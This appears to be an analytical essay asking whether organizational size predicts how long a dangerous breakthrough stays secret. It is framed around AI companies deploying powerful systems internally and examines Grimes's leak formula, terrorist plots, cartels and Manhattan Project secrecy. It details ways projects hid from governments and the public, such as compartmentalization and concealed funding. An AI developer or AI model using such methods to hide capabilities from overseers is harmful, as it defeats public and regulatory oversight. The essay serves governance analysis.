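# Does organizational size predict whether a dangerous technical breakthrough stays secret?

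## What counts as keeping a breakthrough secret, and what counts as size?

Organizations that discover something dangerous, such as a new weapon or a way to break codes, often try to keep it secret. A common rule of thumb is that small groups succeed and large ones leak. Whether this is true matters for artificial intelligence, because a company could train a system far more capable than anything on the market and tell nobody for months. Governments should expect the worst surprises from small laboratories if the rule is right, but they need to watch somewhere else if it is wrong or holds only for some kinds of secret.

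The capability that raises the most concern is transformative AI, which Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. This definition depends on a system's consequences, whatever its design, and those consequences take time to appear. A company may use a working system internally for a long period before the public can use it, and during that period nobody outside can examine it. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Apollo Research counts automated AI research among the most consequential uses a company can make of a model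 deployed this way.

### Secret from whom?

*Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, defines a secret as information that one person or organization wants to keep from another. Whether a breakthrough stayed secret therefore depends on who was not supposed to know about it, which might be the general public, a competitor, a foreign intelligence service or the owner's own government.

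A project can succeed with one of these and fail completely with another. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, hid its purpose from the American public but not from Moscow. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) writes that Stalin probably already knew about the bomb when Truman mentioned it to him in 1945, whereas Roosevelt had never told Truman, his vice-president. Spies also told Moscow about Venona, the American effort to decrypt Soviet messages, while officials kept it from Truman. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the bomb project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies.

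A company could hide a system from its regulator while a foreign intelligence service steals it. For people worried about transformative AI arriving unannounced, the most important audiences are governments and the public. A rival that quietly finds out doesn't help them, and may just keep the secret too.

### The fact and the recipe

An existence secret is the fact that a capability exists, and a method secret is the knowledge of how to reproduce it. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) makes a related distinction between deep secrets, where outsiders don't know that anything is being hidden, and shallow ones, where outsiders know that something is being hidden but not what it is. An organization that loses its existence secret but keeps its method secret is left with a shallow secret.

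Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the existence secret, that atomic weapons were feasible, as "just a single bit of information" but still ranks it among the most important secrets of the war. Governments did not know how much a bomb would cost or whether it would take years or decades. A government that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon, so Ord compares their position to an auction in which the losers also have to pay. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet leadership immediately scaled up its program. Method secrets contain much more information. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that spies had delivered some 10,000 typewritten pages.

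A thief who copies every file, even 10,000 pages, may still have to hire people with the skill to use them. Shapin borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that, which a spy can write down or photograph, and knowing-how, the unwritten skill of making and operating things. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made much the same point to Congress in 1945. In testimony reprinted in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter from a handbook on classifying government information, he divided the atomic secrets into established science, the solutions to hundreds of practical problems, and the skill of American workers and managers, which he called the biggest of the three.

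It is hard to decide how precisely to state an existence secret, a difficulty Pozen calls the problem of specification. During the war, everybody assumed that the United States was developing weapons, but hardly anybody guessed that one of them was nuclear. Whether the bomb counts as a deep secret depends on which of those two facts is treated as the secret. The same problem arises with AI. It is publicly known that AI companies train new models all the time, so an existence secret has to be more specific, such as the fact that a particular company has a system with a particular capability.

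### Four endings

A secret ends when an insider discloses it, an outsider detects the project's footprint, someone else rediscovers it, or the owner announces it. An insider here is anyone who knows enough to reveal the secret, whether or not the organization employs them. The footprint is what outsiders can observe of the project, such as buildings, power use, purchases, emissions and hiring.

Disclosure may be deliberate or careless. Theft by a hacker is simplest to count as disclosure too, because it delivers the secret's content even though it needs no willing insider. Many disclosures don't end secrecy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, most of those leaks seem to have been inadvertent, and the bomb still came as news to the world in August 1945. Only a *revealing* disclosure counts as ending secrecy, meaning one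 that gives the intended audience the secret in a form it can recognize.

Outsiders can detect a secret project even if nobody talks, sometimes because of the precautions taken to hide it. Ord recounts that in 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals.

Rediscovery is possible only for certain secrets. The physicist L. N. Ridenour explained why to a Senate committee in 1946, in remarks also reprinted in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. Nobody else can work out a number he has thought of and kept to himself, but anybody with the right laboratory can find the critical mass of uranium-235 for a bomb without his help. The date of an invasion or a product launch is like the number. A technical breakthrough in AI is like the critical mass, because it rests on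 facts about what certain computations do, and those facts are the same everywhere. Trade secret law also allows for independent discovery. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that someone who independently arrives at a company's secret process can even patent it.

Discretion does not prevent rediscovery. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told few people, so the group that knew was about as small as an organization can get. According to Ord, once the discovery of fission became public in early 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the same possibility within about a week. The timing depended on public knowledge and the number of able people thinking about the problem, not on the size of Szilard's circle.

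Owners also disclose secrets on purpose, often only in part. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. Ord explains that Groves commissioned it to draw a hard line between what scientists could now discuss and what could still get them prosecuted. The bomb's existence was no longer secret, and the report revealed much of the method but left out key details such as implosion, the technique for detonating a plutonium bomb. The first version accidentally included a sentence about a problem in running reactors. The editors cut it from the second, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned from the deletion that the problem was important. An AI company usually announces a breakthrough by releasing a product, which reveals what the system can do but very little about how to build it.

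### Four kinds of size

"Large", like "secret", can mean several things. Headcount is everyone who works for an organization or project, whether or not they know its secret. The number of insiders, the people who do know it, is usually much smaller. Footprint is the physical and commercial scale of the work. Outside contacts, such as suppliers, investors and former staff, aren't included in headcount, but some of them are insiders and others see part of the footprint.

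Compartmentalization, the practice of giving each worker only the knowledge the job requires, lets an organization employ many people while few of them know the secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers on the bomb project could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Shapin cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the employees knew that the goal was an atomic weapon. But Oppenheimer insisted that the senior scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, talk across specialties because the work would stall otherwise. Pozen adds that decision-makers overlook facts and keep their biases when few people can challenge them.

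An invented example shows how far measures of size can diverge. Suppose a company of 5,000 people and a startup of 40 make the same breakthrough. Only 15 people at the company know about it, but everyone at the startup does. Suppose also that every 100 insiders in either organization would make an average of one revealing disclosure a year. The leak rate, meaning the expected number of revealing disclosures per year, is then 0.15 for the company and 0.4 for the startup.

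| | Company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 5,000 | 40 |
| Insiders | 15 | 40 |
| Leak rate (per year) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Insiders to the existence secret, once 200 more company staff use the system | 215 | 40 |
| Leak rate for the existence secret (per year) | 2.15 | 0.40 |

The company has 125 times the startup's headcount but less than half as many insiders, so its secret is safer. If it then begins internal deployment and gives the system to 200 more employees, they will see what the system does without knowing how it works. The method secret will still have 15 insiders, but the existence secret will have 215. The company will then have more than five times as many people as the startup who could leak the fact outsiders most need to learn, that the system exists. This situation is likely to be common, because a company gains little from a powerful internal system that hardly anyone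 may use.

The startup's figure is probably too low as well. If it has 40 employees, has briefed five investors, and has five former employees who remember what they worked on, it has 50 insiders.

The table's shakiest assumption is that everyone is equally discreet. Pozen argues that what sorts of people know a secret matters as well as how many, and gives the hypothetical example of a CIA assassination plot. A few intelligence officers with similar training and loyalties can keep the plot secret. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, also learn of it, they may object and tell other officials. Similarly, fifteen engineers who agree with one another may keep a secret better than a group of twelve engineers and three worried lawyers.

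The table also omits the footprint, meaning the machines and electricity each organization used. If both trained the same system in the same way, they needed roughly the same amount of each. At the large company, one more big computing job might go unnoticed among its others. If a startup of 40 people suddenly rents computing power on that scale, its supplier will notice.

Researchers do mix these measures up, sometimes knowingly. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a formula for how soon conspiracies leak. For the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, Grimes counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as knowing the secret, while acknowledging that far fewer probably did. Grimes chose the high figure to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, but that figure makes each real insider look more discreet than the evidence warrants.

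### The secrets nobody can count

Selection bias also limits Grimes's data, as it does every historical comparison of this kind, because secrets that people are still keeping cannot appear in them. The formula draws on three secrets that all came out: the surveillance program, the Tuskegee study in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. A sample of only failures cannot show how often secrecy fails, and it makes secrets look short-lived. By Grimes's estimate, the three lasted 6, 25 and 6 years. A secret that will hold for 80 years cannot be included until those 80 years have passed.

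The problem is worse when comparing organizations of different sizes. Suppose a historian finds 80 exposed projects, 20 from small organizations and 60 from large ones. If there were 100 projects of each kind, the large organizations' projects were exposed three times as often. But if there were 40 small projects and 120 large ones, half of each kind were exposed and size made no difference. The historian can't tell these cases apart without the totals, and nobody can supply them because they include the projects that stayed secret.

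The gaps in the record are probably uneven, too. Shapin observes that official secrecy systems require people to keep documents they might otherwise lose or shred, and that declassification later puts those documents in public archives. A government program that kept its secret for forty years can therefore enter the record as a success, while three researchers who privately agreed to drop a dangerous line of work may have left no paper. If so, the record misses more of small groups' successes, and the rule of thumb could be truer than the surviving cases make it look, though nobody knows by how much. The best partial remedy is to look for secrets that held until their owners chose to release them, and most of those come from declassified weapons and codebreaking programs.

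## Does every extra person who knows raise the chance of a leak?

The usual argument for small groups is that any insider might talk, so a secret with ten insiders should leak about ten times as often as a secret with one. This estimate depends on everyone being equally discreet and on newcomers not changing how anyone else behaves. An eleventh insider whose only job is to catch the other ten being careless could make the secret safer.

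The formula Grimes published in 2016 is the best-known attempt to calculate how the chance of a leak depends on the number of people who know a secret. Grimes, who trained as a physicist and was then working on cancer research at Oxford, wanted to test conspiracy theories. For example, he asked how long NASA's staff could have kept quiet if the agency had faked the Moon landings.

### How the model works

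The model starts with p, the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes assumes that insiders generally try to keep the secret, that a leak from any one of them is enough to end it, and that leaks happen independently of one another. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is then 1 − p, and the chance that all N insiders do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them talks is what remains:

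φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the leak rate of the whole group. If leaks arrive at random at a steady rate φ, which statisticians call a Poisson process, then the chance that the secret has come out by year t is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt)

Suppose 1,000 people share a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a year. The group's leak rate is about 0.095 a year, and the chance of exposure within ten years is about 61 per cent.

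Grimes derived p from his three exposed secrets. For each one, he estimated how many people were involved and how long the secret lasted. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that. The last column of the table below gives the corresponding group leak rates.

| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | Yearly chance per person (p) | Group leak rate per year (φ) |
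|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.12 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.03 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 0.12 |

Grimes used the lowest p, about 4 in a million, in the rest of his calculations so that they would favour secrecy. At that rate, a group's chance of exposure stays below 5 per cent for roughly 12,500 person-years, or about 1,250 people for ten years or 125 people for a century. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable.

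### Why three cases cannot test it

In these cases, the leak rate for the whole group does not rise with the number of people who know. By Grimes's count, PRISM involved 60 times as many people as the FBI laboratory and leaked at the same rate. Tuskegee involved 13 times as many people as the laboratory and leaked at a quarter of its rate.

This isn't evidence that size makes no difference. Once Grimes set the chance of exposure at 50 per cent, the group leak rate had to equal 0.69 divided by the number of years, whatever the size of the group. He then divided that rate by N, the number of people, to get p. If he had counted 300 people for PRISM instead of 30,000, p would have been a hundred times higher and the formula would have fitted the case just as well. Because the formula fits with any N, no case could have contradicted the model.

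A real test would fix p in advance and check whether larger groups get caught sooner. The three cases do badly on this test. PRISM would have had an even chance of exposure within about five weeks if NSA staff had been as likely to leak as the FBI laboratory's staff, and the laboratory would have had an even chance of keeping its secret for about 340 years if its staff had been as discreet as the NSA's. NSA employees may be 60 times as discreet as forensic scientists, but it seems more likely that the values of N are badly wrong.

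The other two figures are headcounts, like the NSA's 30,000. The Tuskegee figure is the current number of officers in the whole US Public Health Service, although the study mainly involved its much smaller venereal disease division. The FBI figure is the number of staff in the modern FBI laboratory. Only 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. If they were the only insiders, p rises to about 0.0044, roughly a thousand times the PRISM figure.

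Overcounting barely weakens Grimes's argument that even extremely discreet conspirators would fail. But it invalidates any comparison between conspiracies of different sizes, because the overcount could be a hundredfold in one case and tenfold in another.

The durations also depend on judgment. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that the Tuskegee study ran for 40 years. Grimes counted only from the 1940s, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, but they had been deceiving the patients since 1932. For the FBI, Grimes considered counting 66 years from the laboratory's founding, but rejected this because early staff probably didn't know their methods were unsound. The longer figure would have cut p by a factor of about twelve.

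### Talking is not the same as exposing

Hagen's more damaging objection is to the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much effect. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had proof.

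The Tuskegee study was similar. Researchers published their results in medical journals during the study, so it was a secret mainly from its patients. Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed it in 1972, had already tried several times. A group of African American professionals, one of whom worked for the Public Health Service, also sent an editorial about the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, without success.

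Grimes's p therefore measures how often somebody talks *and* convinces the public, which is much rarer than talking alone. An extra insider who can only tell a story adds less risk than one who can copy documents. p may be low as much because it is hard to get people to listen as because insiders are discreet.

Hagen also discusses an objection from Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*. The model describes conspirators who leak, but none of the three men who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly reply that all three count as insiders because they worked at the institutions concerned. But then N should include everyone in a position to find out, and neither the size of the conspiracy nor the size of the institution measures that.

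Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make p too high. He argued that his other choices were so generous that the true value was probably even higher, and noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so it can't show whether leaving out unexposed conspiracies makes p too high. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, adds that the sample contains no conspiracies of 10 or 20 people. It therefore provides no evidence about the groups that are supposed to be best at keeping secrets.

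Even Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy has more potential leakers and, other things being equal, is more prone to exposure, though he objects that other things are rarely equal.

### Two mistakes in the mathematics

Grimes also tried to model secrets whose keepers gradually die or disappear, using the same formula with a shrinking N. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halves every ten years, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then, strangely, fell.

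That is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Jonathan Jones compared it to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life if the doctors wait long enough (*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted on the journal's website as nmrqip, 2016). Robbins ran a simulation and traced the error to the formula, which treated the group as if it had always been as small as it was at the end.

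The remedy is to add up the leak rate over time as the group shrinks, which in mathematical notation means replacing φt with an integral:

L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

With this version the curve in the example keeps rising and levels off at about 30 per cent. Grimes thanked Jones for the observation, and the journal published the new formula in March 2016. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) maintained that his conclusions stood because he had calculated them for groups of constant size. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, added that the mistake had made shrinking conspiracies look safer than they were, so fixing it could only strengthen the argument.

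The critics agreed about the constant groups but thought little of the rest. Robbins called it a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged in. Bauch answered that three estimates of p were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Bauch is right if the aim is a rough first guess at p. Tol is right about the effect of group size, and more decimal places or better calculus would not make up for having so few observations.

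A second mistake remained after the correction. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as a rate, but it is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 as a rate can. A million careless people could produce hundreds of leaks a year, but the formula gives at most one. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), a post on the Dutch skeptics' blog Kloptdatwel, explains that the group's leak rate should be N × p.

The two versions give nearly the same result when N × p is small, as it is in all three of Grimes's cases. They differ for the very large groups in the conspiracy theories he examined. He calculated that if the 714,000 employees of eight large drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in 3.17 years. Adding up the individual leak rates gives 2.9 leaks a year and a 95 per cent chance of exposure after about one year. Under Grimes's formula, no group, however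 large, could reach 95 per cent in less than three years.

The cap also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), did the same calculation in weeks and found that 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. Using years, as before, would have given about three years, even with each employee just as likely to leak. The results differ because the cap changed from one leak a year to one leak a week, which is too high to make much difference.

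The corrected rule is simpler than the original. The group's leak rate is N × p, so each extra person adds p, whether ten people or ten thousand already know. Showing whether actual groups behave this way requires other evidence.

### Terrorist plots

Terrorists have strong reasons to keep their plans secret, and police and courts have records of hundreds of plots. Insurers also study these plots because they need to know how often the authorities fail to stop one. *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (Woo, 2016), a paper on the 2015 attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, gives estimates from the risk-modeling company RMS of the chance that intensive British or American surveillance will stop a plot. The chance is 26 per cent for a lone attacker, 46 per cent for two people, 70 per cent for four and 95 per cent for ten. Woo quotes Osama bin Laden advising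 his followers to use no more than ten men for a large operation against the United States.

These figures come from a model much like Grimes's, so they are weaker support for small groups than they seem. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, give the same numbers and the assumption behind them. The model assumes that a plot stays hidden only if no contact gives it away, and that the chance of this is the product of the separate chances. If one person has a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection, two have 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55 per cent, and ten have about 5 per cent. RMS analyzed terrorist social networks to make its estimates, but repeatedly multiplying the first entry by itself reproduces almost the whole table.

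Woo also describes cases that don't fit the multiplication well. Pairs of brothers carried out the Boston Marathon bombing and the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and a married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting. Close relatives need to send each other fewer electronic messages, so the second person adds less risk than a stranger would.

START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, found the opposite pattern in *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), which covers 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015. Plots with more participants, counting everyone who helped plan or prepare as well as the attackers, succeeded more often. Plots that required more preparatory acts, such as meetings or weapons purchases, succeeded less often.

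| Participants | Plots that succeeded | Known preparatory acts | Plots that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0 to 2 | 68% |
| Two or three | 61% | 3 to 5 | 61% |
| Four or more | 73% | 6 to 10 | 54% |
| | | More than 10 | 23% |

START's researchers had expected the result for preparatory acts. They write that the result for participants goes against what most people expect, though it matches their own earlier finding that lone attackers succeeded less often than groups. Their explanation, which they call largely conjecture, is that an attack needs a similar amount of preparation however many people are involved. A lone attacker has to buy the chemicals, rent the van and scout the target, and someone may notice. Four people can divide these jobs so that none of them looks very suspicious.

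However, the study measured success, which depends on more than secrecy. START counted a plot as unsuccessful if the police stopped it, the plotters called it off, or their bomb didn't work. A lone bomber who kept his plan secret but built a dud would therefore count as a failure. A group of four is more likely to include someone who can build a working bomb, so it could leak more than a lone attacker and still succeed more often.

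Police methods may distort the figures for lone attackers as well. Woo notes that undercover agents are especially effective against them, because they often lack the skill to act alone and accept an agent's help. If an agent is part of a plot from early on, its failure is weak evidence of how well one person can keep a secret. The mix of groups in START's sample, which includes far-right, far-left, Islamist and environmental extremists, could matter too. For example, if the environmentalists tended to work in teams and choose unguarded targets, teams would look good at secrecy only because their targets were easier.

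The finding on preparatory acts comes closer to measuring secrecy, because an outsider could notice each act. But most of the acts the researchers counted came from criminal charges, and prosecutors may document a foiled plot more thoroughly than a successful one whose plotters got away. Still, the drop from 68 to 23 per cent is large, and suggests that what a group has to do can matter more than how many people are in it.

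The length of preparation also matters. Among plots with known dates, 83 per cent succeeded if the known preparation lasted three weeks or less, and 60 per cent if it lasted more than four months. Any steady leak rate would produce such a fall, because a longer plot gives people more chances to talk and the police more chances to notice. But the success rate was lowest, at 38 per cent, for plots that took between three and four months, though there were only 16 of them.

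### Cartels

Members of a price-fixing cartel have to hide their agreement from customers and competition authorities. In a large collection of cases, Connor (2011) found that cartels lasted a median of 57 months and a mean of 82. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that many cartels survive, although economists generally expected them to be fragile because each member can profit by cheating on the others.

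A cartel can end without anyone revealing it, so Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, separated "death by antitrust" from natural death, which includes quarrels, defections and the arrival of new competitors. The 1990s cartels in their sample lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. The risk of either kind of death rose significantly after 1995, when authorities began to pursue international cartels more vigorously. Cartels that punished members for suspected cheating were more likely to die naturally.

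That study's main findings concern enforcement, the members' finances and their relations with one another, not the number of members. Connor's data suggest one reason why the effect of the number of members is hard to isolate. Cartels helped by a third party, such as a trade association, averaged 15.5 member firms, while those with no known helper averaged 4.7. A larger group seems to need more organization to hold together. The helper is an extra insider and adds some risk of a leak, but it may also prevent quarrels that would otherwise end the cartel.

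Connor also found that global cartels lasted 57 per cent longer than the average cartel. They presumably had more insiders, spread over more countries, so a simple count of insiders would suggest that they should have ended sooner. But these data count firms rather than insiders. A cartel of four firms might have eight insiders or eighty, depending on how many sales managers know why prices are going up. Selection bias is a problem here too, because modern cartels mostly enter the data when an authority catches them.

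Cartels are therefore weak evidence in either direction. They show that several organizations with competing interests can share a secret for years, which the rule of thumb gives little reason to expect. The jump in the danger after 1995 also suggests that how long a secret lasts depends on how hard outsiders are looking.

### A formula with more than insiders in it

Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. A fuller formula has to include it, along with the possibility that someone else makes the same discovery:

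total yearly rate = (insiders × leak rate per insider) + detection rate + rediscovery rate

The chance that the secret still holds after t years is e^(−total rate × t). The total rate counts only events that reveal the secret, so it excludes leaks that nobody believes and rediscoveries by rivals who keep quiet. It also excludes announcements, because an owner can choose when to make them. If the rates change from year to year, they have to be added up over time, as in Grimes's correction.

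The parts aren't completely separate. Extra people may send messages that the police intercept, which raises the detection rate, or they may divide the work in a way that lowers it. Keeping the breakthrough's existence secret and keeping its method secret also need separate calculations, since one may be easier to rediscover than the other.

An invented example shows when the number of insiders matters. Suppose a secret has a detection rate of 0.05 a year and a rediscovery rate of 0.25, and each insider adds 0.004, close to the figure for the 28 FBI hair analysts.

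| | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0.04 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Detection | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rediscovery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total yearly rate | 0.34 | 0.70 | 4.30 |
| Time until exposure is as likely as not | 2 years | 1 year | 2 months |

Cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 makes the secret last about six times as long. Cutting it from ten to one adds only about three months, because by then the main danger is that somebody else will make the same discovery.

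The result depends heavily on the leak rate per insider, which is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand across Grimes's cases. At his lowest rate, 1,000 insiders together would add only 0.004 a year, as much as a single insider adds in the table. The secret would then have an even chance of lasting about 2.3 years, whether one person or 1,000 knew it.

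## How did wartime and Cold War projects with thousands of workers stay hidden?

Governments have hidden projects with far more than 1,000 insiders for years, although at the FBI hair analysts' leak rate, 1,000 insiders would probably expose a secret within months. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public until the United States used one. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, began reading German ciphers in 1940, and most of the public first learned of this work in 1974. Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons, posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology business from 1973 until one of its laboratory directors defected in 1989.

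### Half a million workers

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the project's headcount peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Many more people than that could have talked, because workers kept leaving. On average, a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turned over every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250.

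If perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew the goal, as he guessed, there were about 1,250 insiders at the peak. The same share of everyone who ever worked on the project would be nearly 5,000, which is probably too high because so many of those who came and went were construction workers. Most people worked at Hanford or at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and made materials they couldn't identify. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most.

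The army limited the number of insiders by compartmentalizing the work. Its rules divided staff as far as possible into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official report on the bomb, joked that because he ran two divisions, he wasn't allowed to talk to himself.

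Compartmentalization extended to suppliers. Officials split up the blueprints for the production plants so that nobody who held a part could work out the whole. They forbade manufacturers to make and assemble an item in the same place, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several firms. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

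Scientists complained that compartmentalization slowed them down. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if researchers had been free to combine what they knew. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. General Groves believed compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because there was no comparable project without the policy. The project's leaders did make exceptions where the work required them. In June 1943, Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed on a list of named scientists who could exchange specified kinds of information.

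### More than 1,500 leaks

The Federation of American Scientists, citing the Manhattan Project's official history, reports that investigators opened more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onward. If the project employed an average of about 100,000 people over the next two years, that comes to seven or eight cases a year for every 1,000 workers. This is nearly 2,000 times the lowest rate in Grimes's conspiracy data, which counted only leaks that exposed a secret. The project's secrecy therefore depended on workers saying too little, when they did talk, for listeners to understand what they were building.

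Some leaks came close to the truth. In 1943, Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that the Oak Ridge works was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war.

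The government relied on editors to stop such stories, although its press censorship was voluntary. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium and a list of related subjects. Groves had hesitated to allow this because he feared it might do more harm than good. Total silence could also attract attention. At Hanford, where the government had forced about 1,200 residents to move, officials let local papers report on the land purchases as long as they didn't reveal the purpose. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the site, promised the papers the full story once it broke, and he kept that promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

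The worst press leak came in March 1944, when Jack Raper, a columnist for *The Cleveland Press*, published an article about a "forbidden city" he had heard about on vacation in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article in full. Raper named Los Alamos, estimated its population, described its guards and identified Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also reported that mechanics passed unfinished work from one to the next, and that people had heard tremendous explosions.

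But Raper didn't know what the laboratory was for. He repeated local guesses that it was developing poison gas, or a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. The army's security officer at Los Alamos concluded that the columnist had combined gossip with an entry from *Who's Who*. Groves prevented other papers from reprinting the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

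This article connected a leading theoretical physicist with a guarded laboratory and explosives, so a competent spy would have followed it up. Wellerstein found no sign that Germany or Japan did anything with it, and thinks the project was lucky.

### Why Germany and Japan missed it

After the war in Europe ended, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. He suggested that some American dilettante had fooled his own government.

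The transcripts aren't perfect evidence. Some of the scientists may have suspected that the British were listening, and Kurt Diebner, who led a separate German research group, hardly spoke. But Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, also found a list of technical questions that German intelligence sent to an agent in the United States in early 1945. The questions, about heavy water and the coatings on uranium rods, seem to come from somebody trying to build a small reactor. Hanford already had giant reactors that used carbon instead of heavy water. The agent was working under FBI control, which suggests that German espionage was poor.

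The Germans' biggest problem was overconfidence. They believed their uranium research was the best in the world, so they had little reason to check on anybody else's. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Nazi officials and German scientists also thought that nobody could develop a nuclear weapon in time for use in the war. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, partly because their papers on fission had disappeared. The Germans had access to the same clue but did not draw his conclusion.

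Japan got further toward guessing the secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Japanese navy committee that met between July 1942 and March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. The navy had therefore guessed that the project existed but not that it would succeed, which was the more important secret.

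These failures make the Manhattan Project weaker evidence about how headcount affects secrecy. If the German government had expected an American bomb, it might have recruited better agents and made better use of the same 1,500 leaks. Some of the secrecy credited to Groves's rules came from his enemies' mistaken beliefs.

### Seven people in Congress

At first, officials paid for the bomb with money that Congress had given the army's engineers. By early 1944 they needed at least $600 million for the following year, too much to hide that way. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February and four senators in June. The other 524 members of Congress voted on the money without knowing what it was for.

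In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson explains that congressional leaders put $800 million into the military budget under the heading "expediting production". She found no sign in the debates that anyone questioned it. The organizers avoided leaving records. They invited one senator by telephone an hour before a briefing and told him not to tell his staff where he was going.

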